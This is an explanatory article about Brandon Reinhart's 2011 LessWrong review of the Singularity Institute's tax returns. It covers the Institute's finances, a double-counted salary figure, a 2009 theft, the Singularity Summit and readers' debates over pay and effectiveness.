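# "SIAI - An Examination": Brandon Reinhart's 2011 review of the Singularity Institute's finances

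## Who examined the Singularity Institute in 2011, and how?

*SIAI - An Examination* is Brandon Reinhart's review of the finances of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Reinhart, a reader of the web forum LessWrong, published it there on 2 May 2011 after going through eight years of the Institute's tax returns. He judged its finances sound but thought it depended too heavily on a few large donors. He left open how an outsider could tell whether its research was worth the money.

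### The Institute in 2011

MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, lists 2000 as its year of formation and describes its purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". The worry behind that purpose goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far outstrip people. The Institute's Wikipedia article gave this account in April 2011, and a blog's copy of it survives as *Singularity Institute* (2011). The article also described the Institute's proposed answer, which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called "Friendly AI", meaning a powerful AI with goals that keep it from endangering people. In *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, Louie Helm (2011)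 told donors that other work on machine ethics dealt only with limited applications, and that the Institute had worked on the larger problem longer than anybody.

Few people did this work. Yudkowsky was a co-founder and research fellow, and Michael Vassar was president. Anna Salamon, another research fellow, spoke on technological forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute in 2009. That same year, Carl Shulman wrote conference papers on arms control and on machine ethics. The Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on future technology. From 2009 it also ran a Visiting Fellows Program, which housed students and young researchers for short stays. In 2011 it added a one-week "minicamp" and a ten-week "boot camp" in rationality.

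Reinhart published his review on LessWrong, a forum the Institute itself had founded in 2009 to discuss how to reason well. Yudkowsky had written the site's best-known essays, a long series known as the Sequences. In its *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012), the Institute still described itself as maintaining the site, with salaried staff writing much of the core content.

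Outsiders had little other information about the Institute, although its tax returns were public. Several people had asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, whether the Institute deserved their money. In GiveWell's reply, *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer admitted to knowing the subject only from two blogs, LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to Vassar.

### What a Form 990 contains

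Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and anyone may read it. The IRS redesigned the form for the 2008 tax year. According to its *Form 990 Redesign for Tax Year 2008*, a charity describes its programs in Part III and its governance in Part VI, lists the pay of directors, officers and key employees in Part VII, and reports its revenue, expenses and balance sheet in Parts VIII to X.

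Smaller organisations may file the 990-EZ instead of the full Form 990. The 990-EZ was four pages long and the full form was eleven, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New Form 990 Phased in for Smaller EOs* (2008). A charity using the 990-EZ reports its spending on a few broad lines and does not split each kind of cost between programs, administration and fundraising. The 990-EZ also leaves out the full form's governance section.

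Reinhart had short forms for 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2008, and full forms for 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009. The Institute was larger in 2008 than in its early years, but the IRS had temporarily loosened the rules for using the short form, the 990-EZ. The IRS's *Form 990 Series* shows that for 2007, only organisations with receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000 could use it, and three donors alone gave the Institute $323,000 that year. The IRS raised the limits to $1 million and $2.5 million for 2008, while charities got used to the new full form, then halved them for 2009. Donors therefore got less detail for 2008 than for 2007 or 2009.

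The years were hard to compare because Reinhart had to fit the old full form, the short form and the redesigned full form into one spreadsheet, and four of his eight years came from the short form, which had the least detail.

Reading these returns is also less thorough than an audit. An auditor tests a charity's accounts against bank statements, invoices and contracts, and can question the management. Reinhart had the Institute's own summary of its books. He could check whether the sums added up and whether one year's closing balance matched the next year's opening balance, but he would have missed a false entry that added up. He learned of a 2009 theft, for instance, because the Institute had reported it on the form. The IRS also treats an audit as separate from the return. Its *2009 990 significant changes* lists a new question on whether independent auditors had covered the filer in consolidated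 statements.

Reinhart used no auditor's report and could only check the tax returns against one another. A donor today can compare MIRI's returns with its auditors' reports. *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists net assets of $15,242,215, the same figure as on that year's return. For 2023, total assets in the auditors' report and on the return differ by $40.

### From Girl Scout cookies to the finished review

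The idea came from gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on LessWrong. On 24 April 2011, gwern posted *Are Girl Scout Cookies Deliciously Evil?*, which introduced an essay on whether the Girl Scouts were inefficient or corrupt. People kept asking questions about the Singularity Institute that they could have answered from its filings, gwern complained, so the essay used the Girl Scouts to show them how to investigate a charity without relying on GiveWell. It also argued for writing down predictions before looking at the data. As for the Institute, gwern left reading its filings "as an exercise for the reader".

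Reinhart took up the exercise almost at once. A comment under gwern's post, almost certainly by Reinhart, notes the theft, the Institute's dependence on the investor Peter Thiel and its small savings, and proposes a LessWrong "task force" to apply for grants. Reinhart's draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), repeats both the proposal and the phrase "task force". It appeared on 26 April, or 25 April by his own dating.

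Reinhart posted his draft publicly and asked readers to criticise it, warning at the top that he had never looked at non-profit tax documents before. He flagged two apparent errors in the filings and asked for someone else to verify them. According to a dated list of changes, he corrected the figure for Yudkowsky's pay on the first day, extended the revenue and expense tables to cover 2002 to 2009 on the next, and filled in donors and officers' pay on 27 April. When a reader urged him to move the post to LessWrong's front page, he declined to do so until he had finished his to-do list and had someone independent check the points he was unsure of.

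The finished version came out within a week. It adds the two pieces missing from the draft, an analysis of the Summit and a list of the Institute's milestones, and links to the working spreadsheet so that others could redo the calculations. It no longer includes the requests for verification. Reinhart does not name anyone who did the checking, so it is unclear how much took place outside the comment threads.

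Reinhart followed gwern's advice on predictions only loosely. In the draft he recalled wrongly expecting that the Summit lost money, that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000 and that the Institute had a broader base of donors. The examination includes a fourth wrong expectation, that the Institute as a whole ran at a loss. He published all four after seeing the data, so they are better read as a record of what surprised him than as a test of his predictions.

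### The salary counted twice

The draft's worst mistake was to overstate Yudkowsky's pay. In Part VII of the 2009 form, the Institute reported paying him $95,550. In Part III, on line 4c, it listed $83,934 in expenses for a program under which Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences and was turning them into a book. Reinhart mistook these expenses for a payment on top of the salary, in effect a bonus for finishing the essays. The draft therefore gave readers the false impression that a charity raising roughly half a million dollars a year had paid him $179,484, the sum of the two entries.

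But a charity reports by person in Part VII and by activity in Part III. *New Form 990 What it Means 2009* (2009), a slide deck for non-profits by the accounting firm Gelman, Rosenberg & Freedman, explains that Part III calls for the achievements and expenses of the three largest programs. When a program consists of one man writing, most of its expense is his salary. That salary appears on the form once under his name and again under the work it paid for, so adding the two entries together counts it twice.

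Yudkowsky saw the draft and objected in the comments. He wrote that he had received only his standard salary in 2009, and that $84,000 sounded right. He later attributed the higher figure in Part VII to a payroll error. Reinhart rechecked the form and found that he had counted some money twice. He explained that he would have noticed this if he had added up the program entries in Part III, and would also have seen that the total there does not feed into the main accounts. He apologised, and Yudkowsky replied that no apology was needed because Reinhart had written without malice.

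The layout of the form supports Yudkowsky's correction, so we don't have to rely on his word, though he had an obvious interest in the answer. gwern, who had skimmed the filings earlier, also said the supposed Sequences payment was the only thing in the draft that looked wrong. Still, the correction came from Yudkowsky, whose own pay was in question. A similar mistake about an expense that nobody on LessWrong knew about first-hand might well have stayed in.

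According to Reinhart's dates, the error lasted less than a day, but readers had time to react to it. One past donor called the payment the worst thing they had ever learned about the Institute, then added a note that it was a false alarm. Another reader called $180,000 "ludicrous" and calculated that each dollar given to the Institute amounted to a 28-cent raise for a man already earning that much. A third was not surprised by the number, having always assumed that the money went to high salaries. When Yudkowsky pointed out that the number was false, this reader gave the Institute $10, partly as a penance.

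### How independent was Reinhart?

Reinhart declared that he had no affiliation with the Institute and had never given it money. In the finished post, he added that before he started writing, he had pledged to pay for somebody's place at the rationality minicamp. He had left this pledge out of the draft's disclaimer. He was therefore already a prospective donor and was deciding whether to give more.

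The draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, was also meant to help the Institute raise money. Much of it lists ways LessWrong readers could do this, including grant applications, software sales, prize competitions and crowdfunding. Most of that list is gone from the finished post, but Reinhart still urged donors to announce their gifts publicly so that others would follow. He wrote that he had come to believe donating was valuable and could not hide that belief. He said he aimed to give readers the means to decide for themselves. He ended by resolving to donate beyond his pledge. His LessWrong user page shows a later comment, written after the Institute was renamed MIRI, in which he reported sending it a donation.

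Reinhart got some of his information from the Institute. He relied on a conversation with its staff for Thiel's 2006 donation and for his belief that 2010 had been the best year yet for donations. The 2010 donor figures came from a page on the Institute's website. Michael Anissimov, who compiled the page for the Institute, wrote in a comment under the draft that it was his best effort, based on thousands of PayPal records that mixed gifts with Summit tickets. One commenter replied that a $1,000 gift was missing.

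Reinhart's sympathies don't make the numbers from the filings suspect, since anybody could download the same forms and check them. He also published things a promoter would have played down, including the theft, the discrepancies between filings and the reliance on Thiel. His sympathies matter more where he goes beyond the forms, as when he calls the Institute's use of its funds "highly efficient". A tax return shows what a charity spent, but judging efficiency also requires some measure of what the spending achieved. Reinhart knew he had no such measure for the research. His list of next steps for the examination included asking GiveWell for expert advice and finding a way to check whether the Institute was meeting its goals.

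### The update that did not appear

Reinhart's most recent return was for 2009, and he promised to add the next one. On 13 December 2011 he put a notice at the top of the post saying that an update with the 2010 data was in progress and should be done by the end of the week. Two weeks later, a commenter called Grognor recommended the examination to potential donors under Helm's fundraising post and said that Reinhart was apparently behind schedule. He seems never to have finished the update. The notice is still there, the text below it still refers to the 2010 form as something to come, and no separate update appears on his user page.

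The missing 2010 figures are now easy to find. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profit filings, shows that the Institute took in $914,898 that year, spent $644,669 and ended with net assets of $439,831. An update would also have let Reinhart test Yudkowsky's account of the payroll error. Reinhart reasoned that if the payroll company had booked Yudkowsky's January 2010 pay in 2009, the 2010 form should show a salary one month short.

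## What did the filings show, and do the figures hold up?

### Yearly balances

*SIAI - An Examination* reports that the Institute took in more than it spent in every year covered except 2008. Reinhart had weakly expected the charity to lose money, but he knew little about non-profit finances. He thought the Institute had spent some of its 2007 surplus in 2008. Several large gifts arrived in 2007, which fits that explanation, but the explanation is an inference from the totals.

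Reinhart pointed out that even after these surpluses, the Institute's assets would not cover a year of spending. The 2010 return shows that it ended the year with $439,831. ProPublica puts that year's surplus at $270,229, so the Institute must have started with about $169,602. The opening balance would have paid for just over three months of the year's spending, and the closing balance for about eight months.

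The theft of $118,803 in 2009 helps explain the low opening balance. Reinhart mentions it separately from the Institute's expenses, as the reason year-end assets were lower than expected, so the surplus he found for 2009 probably does not subtract the theft.

Reinhart also took the growth in assets as a sign that the Institute was good at using its funds. But assets grow whenever a charity spends less than it receives, whether or not it spends the money well.

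Reinhart presented most of the yearly totals as charts. The table below lists the balances he wrote out, along with two from the 2010 return.

| Date | Balance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | $32,450 | Reinhart's corrected sum |
| End of 2005 | $165,284 | What Reinhart expected from the earlier accounts |
| Start of 2006 | $95,105 | The Institute's 2006 return |
| End of 2009 | $169,602 | Net assets at the end of 2010, less the 2010 surplus |
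| End of 2010 | $439,831 | The Institute's 2010 return |

### The two filing errors

Reinhart found two errors in the returns. The larger is that the balance for the end of 2005 doesn't match the balance for the start of 2006.

The smaller discrepancy is trivial. The Institute's 2004 return gave a closing balance of $32,445.76, but Reinhart calculated $32,450.41. He reported a discrepancy of $4.86, though the figures differ by $4.65. The Institute opened 2005 with the correct balance, and he reasonably attributed the error to a typo.

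The 2006 gap is $70,179, more than 40% of the balance Reinhart expected, and here his subtraction is right. He noticed that the Institute had reported about $72,000 of program expenses in one part of its 2005 return, and suggested that it had not included all of them in its main accounts for that year. If so, the Institute had already spent the money, and the lower balance is correct.

This is plausible but still a guess. The two amounts differ by $1,821, and Reinhart had no ledger or bank statement to connect them. He assured readers that the money was not missing, citing later returns that carried the expected values forward. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since later returns can agree with one another without showing what happened between 2005 and 2006.

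His claim about surpluses holds with either figure. The Institute began 2005 with $32,450, so its balance grew that year by about $132,800 using the higher figure or about $62,700 using the lower one. Readers can find the returns for every year from 2000 to 2022 through MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* web page, but the accountants' reports there begin with 2012.

### Income and large donors

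Nearly all of the Institute's income came from donations and, from 2007, the Singularity Summit. It also earned some interest and small sums such as Amazon commissions. Reinhart found that donations grew steadily, with a marked rise from 2006 as large donors began to give.

Donations were still growing fast when Reinhart wrote. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011 and published his notes. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, told him afterwards that gross receipts for 2009 had been $631,794. On its 2009 return the Institute reported $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from its conference, which together come within $5,000 of Willey's figure. According to ProPublica, the Institute's revenue for 2010 was $914,898, of which $756,002 came from contributions, about 75% more than in 2009. Staff had called 2010 the best year yet, and they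 were right about the amount of money.

Reinhart found that a few people supplied most of the Institute's money. He had imagined that it was funded by small gifts from futurists and LessWrong readers. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Their $323,000 made up most of that year's donations.

The Institute still depended heavily on Thiel three years later. Staff told Karnofsky that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would be 36% to 50% of the total. His true share was probably lower, because staff underestimated the total. If he gave the full $250,000 in 2010, it was about a third of that year's contributions. A charity that loses a donor of that size has to cut back or find another donor quickly, and the Institute started the year with only enough money to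 cover a few months' spending.

Reinhart believed the donor base was getting broader, but his evidence for this is weaker. He left known gifts under $5,000 out of his donor table and warned that it was incomplete. The table can therefore show that large donors dominated, but not how many small donors there were or whether their share was rising. His figure for the number of donors in 2010 came from staff.

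### Programs and officers' pay

Reinhart thought program expenses had grown "not unreasonably" while officer compensation had fallen steadily from a peak in 2006. He concluded that the Institute was managing its money carefully and putting more of it into programs than into officers' pay. The totals may well be right, but his reading of them has several problems.

Reinhart's program column leaves out part of what the programs cost. He noted that some spending on the Summit and the Visiting Fellows Program was in his "other" category, and that the Institute had spread the $101,577 cost of the 2007 Summit over several parts of the form. Officers' pay can also be program spending, as Yudkowsky's pay for writing was. A rise or fall in officer compensation therefore doesn't show whether less or more money went to the Institute's mission.

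The 2006 peak may also partly reflect a change in how the Institute reported pay. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and noted on its returns that it used no public funds for them because he was also an officer. From 2006 it reported all pay for key officers as salary. Reinhart kept grants and officer compensation in separate columns, so some of the 2006 jump could be Yudkowsky's pay moving from one column to the other.

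Reinhart reports that Yudkowsky's salary rose by 20% in 2008, so the later decline in total officer pay must have come from other officers, who either earned less or left. The decline therefore doesn't show that the Institute was holding salaries down. It also may not have lasted. The Institute paid Yudkowsky and Vassar $147,633 between them in 2009, and ProPublica lists $201,200 in executive compensation for 2010. Unless other officers were also paid in 2009, the total rose by more than a third.

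Reinhart's statement to donors that most of their money would go to staff and programs is better supported. In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky that salaries were about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for Salamon. The Visiting Fellows Program cost about $15,000 a month. Most of the fellows got only room and board, while two researchers and the program's manager, Jasen Murray, also received $1,500 a month. Together, the four salaries and the program would come to about $406,000 a year, out of total spending that staff put at around $500,000.

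Karnofsky and the Institute agreed to publish these as rough numbers. Actual spending in 2010 was $644,669. The difference of about $145,000 is close to what the Summit brought in that year, so staff may have left the conference out of their estimate.

### Yudkowsky's salary

Reinhart had guessed that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, which he saw as a programmer's salary less a discount for working at a non-profit. The 2009 return listed $95,550, but Yudkowsky said the payroll error had added his first month's pay for 2010 to that figure, and that his salary had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010.

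If the $95,550 covers thirteen equal months, each month's pay was $7,350 and a normal year's was $88,200. Neither Reinhart nor Yudkowsky did this calculation. The total divides evenly by thirteen, while dividing it by twelve gives $7,962.50, a less likely monthly salary. This is weak evidence that the figure covers thirteen months, since it rests on a single number.

The result is also higher than the other two figures for his pay, which are the $83,934 program entry that Yudkowsky had said sounded about right and the $80,000 that staff gave Karnofsky. An extra month of pay explains much of the gap but not all of it, since thirteen months would come to $91,000 at $84,000 a year and less than $87,000 at $80,000 a year. The Institute may have counted about 5% of his time towards other work, and staff may have rounded loosely to $80,000, but no document confirms either.

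Yudkowsky later added that the payment had gone out on 31 December instead of 1 January. A colleague who joined soon afterwards remembered discussing the mistake at the Institute. The best test is still Reinhart's proposal to check whether the 2010 return shows a salary one month short. ProPublica's summary of that return gives only a combined total for all the executives, so the test requires Yudkowsky's line on the form itself.

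Yudkowsky's normal salary was therefore probably between $80,000 and $88,000. That is more than Reinhart guessed, but he didn't find it excessive, because he thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more as a software developer in private industry, though he gave no salary data to support this. The return lists Vassar's pay as president as only $52,083.

### The Singularity Summit

The Institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Reinhart wrote that the Summit was free until 2008, when the Institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. He also wrote that the Institute first earned revenue from the Summit in 2007, which is odd if the event was still free that year.

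The Institute did charge for the Summit in 2007. Emerson (2007) advertised tickets at $50 in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* and said that this kind of event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. Reinhart took his date from Yudkowsky's announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), which warned that registration cost "actual money this year" and explained that earlier Summits had attracted the media but had not raised funds. This is understandable, since at $50 a ticket the Institute would have needed more than 2,000 paying guests to cover the 2007 Summit's cost of $101,577 without sponsors.

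Reinhart's most encouraging finding was that the Summit produced a surplus in 2010. He published it before he had the 2010 return and gave no source for it. Staff had told Karnofsky a few months earlier that the Summit was slightly "revenue-positive". The finding is probably true, but it came from the people who ran the conference, not from the filings.

The 2010 return shows that the Institute's program revenue, which then came entirely from the Summit, fell about 18%, from $194,686 in 2009 to $158,891 in 2010. Reinhart had described the Summit as bringing in more each year. The Institute may have recorded some sponsorship as contributions in one year and not the other. If it did not, the Summit must have cost less than $158,891 to make a surplus in 2010. One commenter recalled that the organisers saved money that year by serving food at a nearby café instead of using the hotel's more expensive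 catering.

Reinhart had believed that the Summit lost money, and he listed this among the expectations he had got wrong. He was too hard on himself, because he may have been right about some years. He said the Summit became profitable in 2010, but all the returns he had were for earlier years, and for those he said only that revenue had kept pace with costs.

Reinhart argued that the Summit's benefits were "effectively free" because the event paid for itself, but this may not account for staff time. The organisers could have been doing other work, and their time would appear as a Summit expense only if the Institute had assigned part of their salaries to it.

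The benefits are even harder to establish. Reinhart cited rising attendance, hundreds of thousands of online viewers, and coverage in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *TIME*. He reasoned that such coverage would make ideas about advanced AI less shocking, so experts would fear ridicule less and more of them would work on the risks. He wrote that losing the Summit would be "a blow to ensuring a safe future".

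Each of these steps is possible, but Reinhart had evidence only for the coverage and the audience. He didn't name anyone who had taken up research because of a Summit, or any donor who had first heard of the Institute there. He admitted that the success of a conference is hard to judge because many of the benefits come later.

### Papers, talks and events

Reinhart compiled a list of the Institute's research output from 2005 to 2009. He said the list was incomplete, and he copied its most detailed part, the 2009 papers and talks, from the Institute's own website.

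For 2005, Reinhart lists an essay by Yudkowsky on what makes a good explanation, Yudkowsky's chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and several talks by the Institute. For 2006 to 2008, when the large donations began, he lists no research papers. The entries for those years are three Summits, a blog, a series of interviews, an introductory video, a summer intern program and expanded fundraising.

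Reinhart lists much more for 2009, including the Sequences, the launch of LessWrong, and ten papers and talks by the Institute's researchers. Four of the papers went to two conferences on computing and philosophy. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote a fifth, on a mathematical problem in how an idealised AI would weigh its options. Salamon gave one of the five talks by invitation at the Santa Fe Institute, and the other four were at the Singularity Institute's own Summit. Outsiders had therefore chosen to hear only some of this work.

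Reinhart judged that the Institute spent less in 2009 than in 2008 and was more productive, since it held a larger Summit and started the Visiting Fellows Program. His comparison counts activities but doesn't assess what they achieved.

His broader verdict, that the allocation of funds was "highly efficient", has the same weakness. Donors could agree on every number in the filings and still disagree about whether the money was well spent. In the 2009 return, the $83,934 for Yudkowsky's writing is the closest thing to a price on a piece of intellectual work. A donor who thinks the Sequences brought capable people to the problem of AI risk might consider that a bargain, while one who wanted technical results on how to build a safe AI might not count the essays at all.

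"Tax documents can only tell us so much," Reinhart wrote in his conclusion, and he asked how donors could verify the value of the Institute's core research in future years. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong user, examined the Institute's output more directly that September in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, which compared it with that of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Sotala wanted to know which of the two made better use of his donations, so he counted only concrete outputs and left out successful fundraising and new hires. The Oxford group had published a report on its achievements for those years, but the Singularity Institute had no equivalent, so Sotala had to take most of its record from its blog. He added citation counts from Google Scholar, but warned that these included self-citations and some pages that shouldn't count as citations.

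## What did readers and the Institute's staff say in reply?

The draft alone drew 91 comments. Once Yudkowsky cleared up the mistake about his salary, readers hardly discussed the spreadsheet. They argued about the theft, what Yudkowsky was worth, where the Institute should be based and, to a lesser extent, whether its work did any good. Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, Michael Anissimov and Louie Helm commented for the Institute.

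Helm treated *SIAI - An Examination* as a chance to recruit fundraisers. He asked readers to join the Institute's page on Causes, a Facebook fundraising service, where the total raised had stalled at $9,606.01. That made it roughly the 350th most popular cause. A reader later noted that the page had passed $10,000.

### The theft

The Institute lost $118,803, nearly a fifth of its gross receipts for 2009. On its tax return, it blamed a contractor and said only that it was seeking the money back. One reader of the draft found it hard to imagine how anyone could steal so much, and asked whether the Institute had recovered any of it and whether it still trusted a contractor with access to more than $100,000.

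Some of the story had already come out in December 2009, when police arrested a suspect on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy over a $51,000 loss at the Institute. Vassar wrote in an email that month that the Institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it. He said the pending legal action limited what he could say, and invited people to write to him with questions. The police figure is less than half the loss on the return. A commenter supposed that the Institute had since discovered more missing money. The police may also have counted only one person's share, since the Institute later said that two people had stolen from it.

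Staff said in comments on the draft that only the contractor had the relevant access to the accounts. They said the job required that access, but the Institute's controls on it had obviously been too weak. The usual safeguard is to have a second person review the work of whoever handles the money. By 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer had full access, and the case was in criminal court.

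A reply under the examination gave more detail on the new controls. Board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. The board now consisted of three major recent donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky. Donors have good reason to watch an account that holds their own money, so this was a sensible fix as long as they kept checking it.

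One critic wanted to see a civil complaint, reasoning that there should be one on the public record if the Institute was pursuing restitution. When told that the case was criminal, the critic asked instead for the police report, the contractor's name and a copy of the contract, and asked how publishing them could harm the Institute's chances of getting its money back. Nobody answered. There are ordinary reasons not to name someone awaiting trial, and donors would have learned little from the name about whether their money was now safe. But the critic also suspected the Institute of keeping quiet out of embarrassment, and the best reply to that would have been a fuller account of what had gone wrong.

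The critic thought the embarrassment was deserved. Staff often said their work depended on funding, so anyone who believed the Institute was reducing the risk of human extinction had to conclude that the theft had slightly increased it. The Institute also taught a way of thinking that was supposed to help with everyday goals as well as AI, yet it had failed to protect itself from a very common risk. Another reader answered that careful reasoning only helps people choose among the possibilities they have thought of, and that the imagination needed to think of more is hard to teach. This is true, but it is a weak excuse for the Institute, because it takes little imagination to foresee that someone with sole control of an account might steal from it.

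Others worried that the Institute's AI work could be stolen too. One commenter argued that code is not much harder to steal than money, and that an organisation studying advanced AI should protect its work as strictly as laboratories protect the most dangerous germs. Someone replied, conceding that one failure of internal controls is real evidence that there will be others, but adding that Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff did their AI work separately from the Summit and the fellows program, and that people usually accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive. Another reader, with no ties to the Institute, was 95% confident that its rules for handling code were stricter than its rules for handling money. Several people pointed out that the Institute was not yet building an AI, so there was little to steal.

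The theft came up again in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute and complained about how little it had said publicly about the loss. In the discussion that followed, a commenter said that thefts of this size are more common than they look, and mentioned a charity that had lost more and told nobody. The commenter wrote that donors punish a charity for admitting a theft and don't reward it for being honest.

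Yudkowsky replied that the board had expected this and discussed it before deciding to report the loss. The board didn't want secrets that somebody could expose later, and it felt it owed donors honesty. He had also read that a typical embezzler moves through many non-profits before one accepts the embarrassment and goes to the police. These are good reasons, but the board had less choice than he implied. On the redesigned Form 990, a charity must say whether it learned of a material diversion of its assets during the year, so the Institute could not have hidden the theft without answering falsely. Another commenter thought the Institute had made things worse for itself by disclosing only part of the story, which left outsiders to guess what had happened and how the Institute had responded.

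Luke Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) gives the fullest account of the outcome. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, wrote that two former employees had stolen $118,000. Earlier that year the Institute had won stipulated judgments (court orders on terms both sides had agreed to) requiring them to repay everything, and it had so far recovered "several thousand dollars". He added that the Institute had merged its accounts so that there were fewer to watch, and that at least three staff members and a treasurer from outside the staff and board now checked them regularly.

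Muehlhauser's account differs from the 2009 return, which mentions a single contractor and no employees. He also doesn't say how the criminal case ended, and an agreed order to repay money is not a conviction. The Institute appears to have published nothing later about how much it recovered. In July 2012, two and a half years after the arrest, it was still missing most of the money.

### What was Yudkowsky worth?

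In a comment on the draft, a reader, Johnicholas, proposed testing Reinhart's comparison of Yudkowsky with a software developer by having Yudkowsky take outside work half-time to find out what employers would pay him. Another reader, gjm, objected that this would measure the wrong skill. That seems right, since the Institute paid Yudkowsky to write and do research, while a software company would have paid him to program. The test would also have taken half his working time.

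Commenters on the examination also disagreed about Reinhart's claim that Yudkowsky could earn more elsewhere. One had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially good programmer and wanted a "probably" in the claim. Another thought it fairer to ask what he would be earning if he had worked as a programmer for as long as the Institute had existed. A commenter who claimed experience in finance said that a bank or hedge fund would easily pay as much to anyone who knew some mathematics, and that connections or nerve could probably make up for Yudkowsky's lack of a degree.

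The reader who wanted the "probably" then questioned why any of this mattered. A negotiated salary falls somewhere between the least the employee will accept and the most the employer will pay. A job in industry affects that minimum only if the employee would leave for it. Nobody in the discussion suggested that Yudkowsky was about to leave, so his possible earnings as a programmer gave donors little help in judging what the Institute needed to pay him.

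Yudkowsky defended his own salary without appealing to the job market. He wrote that he was on the "critical path" for the Institute's mission, and that a lower salary would force him to spend time and energy on getting by. He added that, if all went well, "future intergalactic civilizations" would find both that saving and humanity's decision to give the Institute less than a million dollars a year incredibly stupid. One reader responded with a sketch of Yudkowsky in a coffee shop, ordering a triple chocolate muffin for the sake of the galaxy. Another accused him of self-importance.

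Apart from the galaxies, this is the ordinary argument that if an organisation depends on one person's time, it is a false economy to make that person worry about rent. But a donor has to believe already that Yudkowsky's work is that important, and many readers had come to the thread to find out whether it was. The argument also doesn't settle his salary, since enough to keep his mind on his work might be $50,000 or $90,000.

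Readers tried to estimate the number from the cost of living. One had programmer friends in San Francisco who warned that moving there for less than $90,000 would "feel like subsistence". Vassar's pay for 2009 was little more than half of Yudkowsky's. One commenter thought this was too little for New York or San Francisco, "Or North Dakota, for that matter". Another guessed that Vassar's household had other income and that the Institute paid each person roughly the minimum needed to keep them effective, which would explain the difference between the two salaries, but admitted to speculating on limited data.

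An Australian reader who earned less than Yudkowsky asked how much Yudkowsky gave to charity, since he called on others to donate. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky advised people to work where they have an advantage over others and to give money where it does the most good. By that reasoning, he should both work for the Institute and donate to it, so the only sensible way for him to give was to accept a lower salary, until a further cut would harm his work. The Australian accepted this but still wanted to know where that point lay, because anyone who gives seriously has to decide how much to keep.

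### A cheaper place to work

Reinhart advised the Institute to consider moving to "a cheaper part of the planet". He reasoned that its researchers would have to work for less than the market rate or for nothing, so they should live where money went further. Readers noted that GiveWell had just moved to India temporarily. However, GiveWell had gone partly to study Indian charities, a reason the Institute didn't have.

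In comments on the draft, Shulman and gwern argued against moving out of the Bay Area because the Institute needed to be near its donors and collaborators. In comments on the examination, a reader suggested a compromise: a full-time networker would stay in the Bay Area while the theorists lived somewhere cheap. The objection was that colleagues work together less easily by email than in person. One commenter recommended Skype, and another suggested moving only the Institute's legal base.

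A rough calculation supports Shulman and gwern. If moving to a cheaper city had cut the $406,000 a year spent on the main salaries and the fellows program by a quarter, the Institute would have saved roughly $100,000, about 13% of its 2010 contributions. Thiel alone gave more than twice that amount. A move would therefore have lost money if it had put off one or two of the largest donors, or even led them to give somewhat less. The case for moving would have been stronger for a charity that relied on small online gifts.

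### Did the money do any good?

Few readers pressed the question Reinhart had left open, which was whether the Institute did anything useful with its money. One who did wrote that they would "rather have seen more of the analysis" on that question, and that they had reached a different conclusion from Reinhart's. Someone asked what that conclusion was and why, and apparently never got an answer. Another reader felt more confident in the Institute after reading the post.

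Some suggested things to measure, such as the growth of LessWrong, media coverage and website traffic. These are easy to count, and donors could have used them to judge whether the Institute was attracting attention, but not whether its research was correct. One reader made a more modest case for the Summit, arguing that it spread interesting ideas about technology and brought different fields together. The reader thought this made it worth holding even if it lost money, and even for people who thought a singularity very unlikely.

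A reader who was considering a large donation asked the staff to write down their reasons for their more controversial views, such as the belief that an AI might improve very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reader said Yudkowsky seemed in conversation to assume a lot that he had never explained in print. If the Institute was wrong about these things, it could be wasting its time, and the reader wanted to be sure before giving much. One respondent offered to answer questions, but only in person. They said the full answer was dozens of pages long and would go into a book that needed more funding, and that releasing parts of it early would ruin its impact.

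Someone also posted a link to Karnofsky's interview with the Institute's staff. They described Vassar's plan for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of well-known experts who would make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. The plan was meant partly to show that there is a general skill of making sense of the world. One reader couldn't see what diet had to do with the risks of AI and came away less hopeful about the Institute. Another pointed out that academics already publish survey papers for this purpose and asked why Vassar's panel would do better.

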